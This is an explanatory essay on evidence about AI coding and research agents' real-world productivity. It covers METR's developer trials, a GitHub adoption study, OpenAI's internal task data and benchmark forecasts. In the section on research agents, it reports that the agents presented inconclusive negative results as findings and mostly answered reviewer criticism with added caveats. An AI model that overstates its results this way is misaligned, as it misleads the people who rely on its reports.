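The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, and 16 people is a small sample. The setting was also hard for AI, since the developers already knew their projects well. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't apply to all programming, and think AI might help a lot on new projects or unfamiliar code.

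Other experiments support that warning. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three trials in which companies gave a random subset of their developers an AI tool that suggests code. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most. Becker and colleagues object to measures like task counts because AI may lead people to split the same work into more pieces. That could explain part of the difference from METR's result, but so could the experience of METR's volunteers.

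### The 2026 follow-up

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then, more developers were using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work through a whole job alone. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

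METR thinks the real gain is probably larger. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has eight jobs that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI cuts her total from 56 hours to 20. If she keeps the two long jobs out of the trial, METR will measure no effect.

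METR also had trouble with the tasks it did get. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this partly on interviews with developers, and the first trial showed how unreliable such reports can be. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

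People still read a firm result into the follow-up, in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complained of posts that cited it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the estimate for the original developers was essentially unchanged. METR had written of "a speedup of -18%", which, read literally, is a slowdown almost identical to the one in the first study.

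### From writing code to releasing it

Both trials timed single jobs, and faster jobs may not lead to more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who seem not to use AI may use it privately.

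The effects grew with each generation of tools. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the developer types, by 140% with agents that work alongside the developer as well, and by 180% once developers also had agents that work alone. But the gains got smaller the closer Demirer and colleagues came to a finished product:

| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
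|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers have told Demirer that they can do in minutes what used to take a day, according to MIT Sloan. That may well be true of writing code, but somebody must still decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a release. Economists call this a weak-link problem, because the steps that haven't improved limit total output. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other.

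Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort that turns it into a product. If both matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ · C⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. The equal weights are only illustrative, but with any weights the gain has a ceiling until people can review and release faster.

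*Vibe Coding* summarises data from the company Faros AI that also suggest review is a bottleneck. By May 2026, individual output among 22,000 developers was still up, but review time, bugs and incidents had all grown several times faster.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces for software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or customers take time to find good ones, and the data can't show which.

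The study has limitations. Adopters chose when to start using AI, although the researchers checked that their activity had not already been rising faster. Most of the data come from public projects, so they are weak evidence about software that firms write for themselves. Releases also vary in how much work they contain, and AI may have made each one bigger or better. A 30% increase in releases would be a large gain for most new tools, and it looks small only next to a seventeenfold increase in code.

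### Research projects that the original authors graded

A programmer can often run a test to see whether code works. Research is harder to check, and companies that want to promote an AI system that does research can submit many of its papers to conferences and mention only the ones that are accepted.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems. They gave agents the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The people who had spent months on each question graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for running experiments, and internet access.

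The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, got negative results that proved little, and presented these as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. More than half of the model budget was unspent at the end, so more money probably wouldn't have got either paper accepted.

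Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were poor enough to make the verdicts clear, and they released materials from the experiment so that other experts could judge. They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and it failed in nearly all the same ways. The experiment still lacks a human comparison. The original research took months, so a good graduate student with six days might have been rejected too. Anthropic and OpenAI have also since released stronger models.

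### What OpenAI's and Google's internal tasks show

AI companies can observe far more research tasks than any outside study. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (posted 6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and that its research staff ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that this ratio measures how long the agents ran, though it may sound like three extra researchers for each real one.

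The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

That month Ramez Naam, a technology commentator and investor, argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such data contradict the benchmark trends. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He says the task lengths projected from METR's time horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. His Google figure comes from a chart covering only one period, which Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. His OpenAI figure is higher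 than the company's own data imply because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), by the same amount, and place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The curve through the two rates for each month then gives these lengths:

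| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure matches Naam's, but partly by luck, since it depends on the curve holding for much shorter tasks and leaves out his adjustments. The table also shows that measured progress depends heavily on the success rate required. At 80%, the length of task that agents could complete hardly grew in seven months, which fits Naam's complaint that real progress is much slower than the forecasts. At 50%, it doubled about every 150 days, which is between METR's estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019.

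Naam acknowledges that METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters had already conceded part of the gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) takes its human times from people who know the field but not the project. METR thought someone who knew the project might be up to ten times faster. If a bug takes a newcomer five hours and the program's maintainer half an hour, an agent that fixes it has completed a five-hour task on METR's scale but perhaps only a half-hour task on OpenAI's.

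This explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it. By Naam's account, METR measured a four-hour horizon at 80% success for Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times his OpenAI figure. His factor of 33 is larger because he compares OpenAI's tasks with a horizon projected for newer models from their scores on Epoch's index. A tenfold difference in human speed would reduce the gap to a factor of between 1.5 and 3.3.

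Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defending its use of METR's test as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". That could be true even if every available benchmark is a poor guide to work inside a laboratory. A reply on the group's blog says that the speed-up AI gives to research is hard to measure and that its absolute level is very uncertain.

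Agents could also speed up research by doing thousands of short tasks, even if they can't complete long ones alone. Naam reports that METR estimates Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and that METR thinks AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. He adds that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report, and that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch's own estimate. The difference is modest given that OpenAI's agents ran 11 times as long in October as in May, although most of the period came before that increase.

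OpenAI's staff value coding agents highly. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The news site Infobae (2026) reports that 27 out of 28 researchers would rather have the newest model than a human engineer with a model from 2024. Given METR's first trial, such answers are weak evidence of how much time agents save, and the choices were hypothetical. Still, people who use agents this much are probably right that they help at least somewhat.

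### Why benchmark gains shrink in practice

Benchmark problems usually come with a full description and a scoring rule, but people at work often find out what they want only when they see a first attempt. Kirgis's agents could follow a research question but couldn't tell when they had answered it well enough. Some of OpenAI's researchers also say agents lack "research taste". Naam thinks benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score the answers.

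People who have worked on a project for years also know things that nobody has written down. Domenic Denicola, one of METR's participants, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. A change to such a project may pass every test and still go against a decision its maintainers made years ago. Several developers in the trial said the AI didn't use this kind of knowledge, and developers were slowed down more on the tasks they knew best.

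They therefore had to check the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. When allowed to use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output. A benchmark score leaves out this work because the test ends when the model submits an answer.

Reliability also varies widely between tasks that look similar to an outsider. According to OpenAI, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models. A researcher who has seen an agent monitor a run perfectly might reasonably expect it to be able to launch one, but it would usually fail. An average success rate therefore doesn't help much in deciding which tasks to delegate. OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement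 since March may come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate.

### Slow adoption or limited systems?

These effects may be weak partly because people only recently started using the tools. A firm that can write three times as much code still has the same reviewers and release dates. It may need a year or two to automate its tests and decide which changes don't need a human reviewer. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow noted a similar mismatch between heavy spending on computers and slow growth in productivity. Until June 2026, even OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked, so its researchers have had only months to reorganise around them.

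Slow adoption can't explain everything. Kirgis's agents worked alone with money to spare, and they still wrote bad papers. OpenAI has more reason than almost any other company to use its agents well, yet the agents still fail at most long tasks. Demirer and colleagues also found that coding activity increased after major new models launched, which suggests that earlier models had limited what developers could do. But that result is only about writing code, and the slow part of the process comes afterwards.

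An experiment could separate the two explanations. Suppose a large company has 40 software teams. It gives 20 of them the newest model and keeps the others on last year's. Within each group, it helps ten teams reorganise, with more automatic tests and smaller releases, and leaves the other ten as they are. After a year it counts finished features that customers use, and subtracts the time spent on repairs. If the reorganised teams do much better even with the old model, slow adoption was the main problem. If the teams with the new model do better whether or not they reorganised, the main problem was the old model. If only teams with both improve much, firms have little reason to reorganise until the models are better.

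The laboratories could make their data more useful by giving every new model the same set of real tasks, so that changes in what people delegate wouldn't affect the results. They would need to record how long each task takes an experienced employee and a newcomer, and count every human intervention. METR is also considering fixed tasks for its next trials, along with shorter and possibly better-paid experiments that more developers would finish. It expects its original design to become less useful as models improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.
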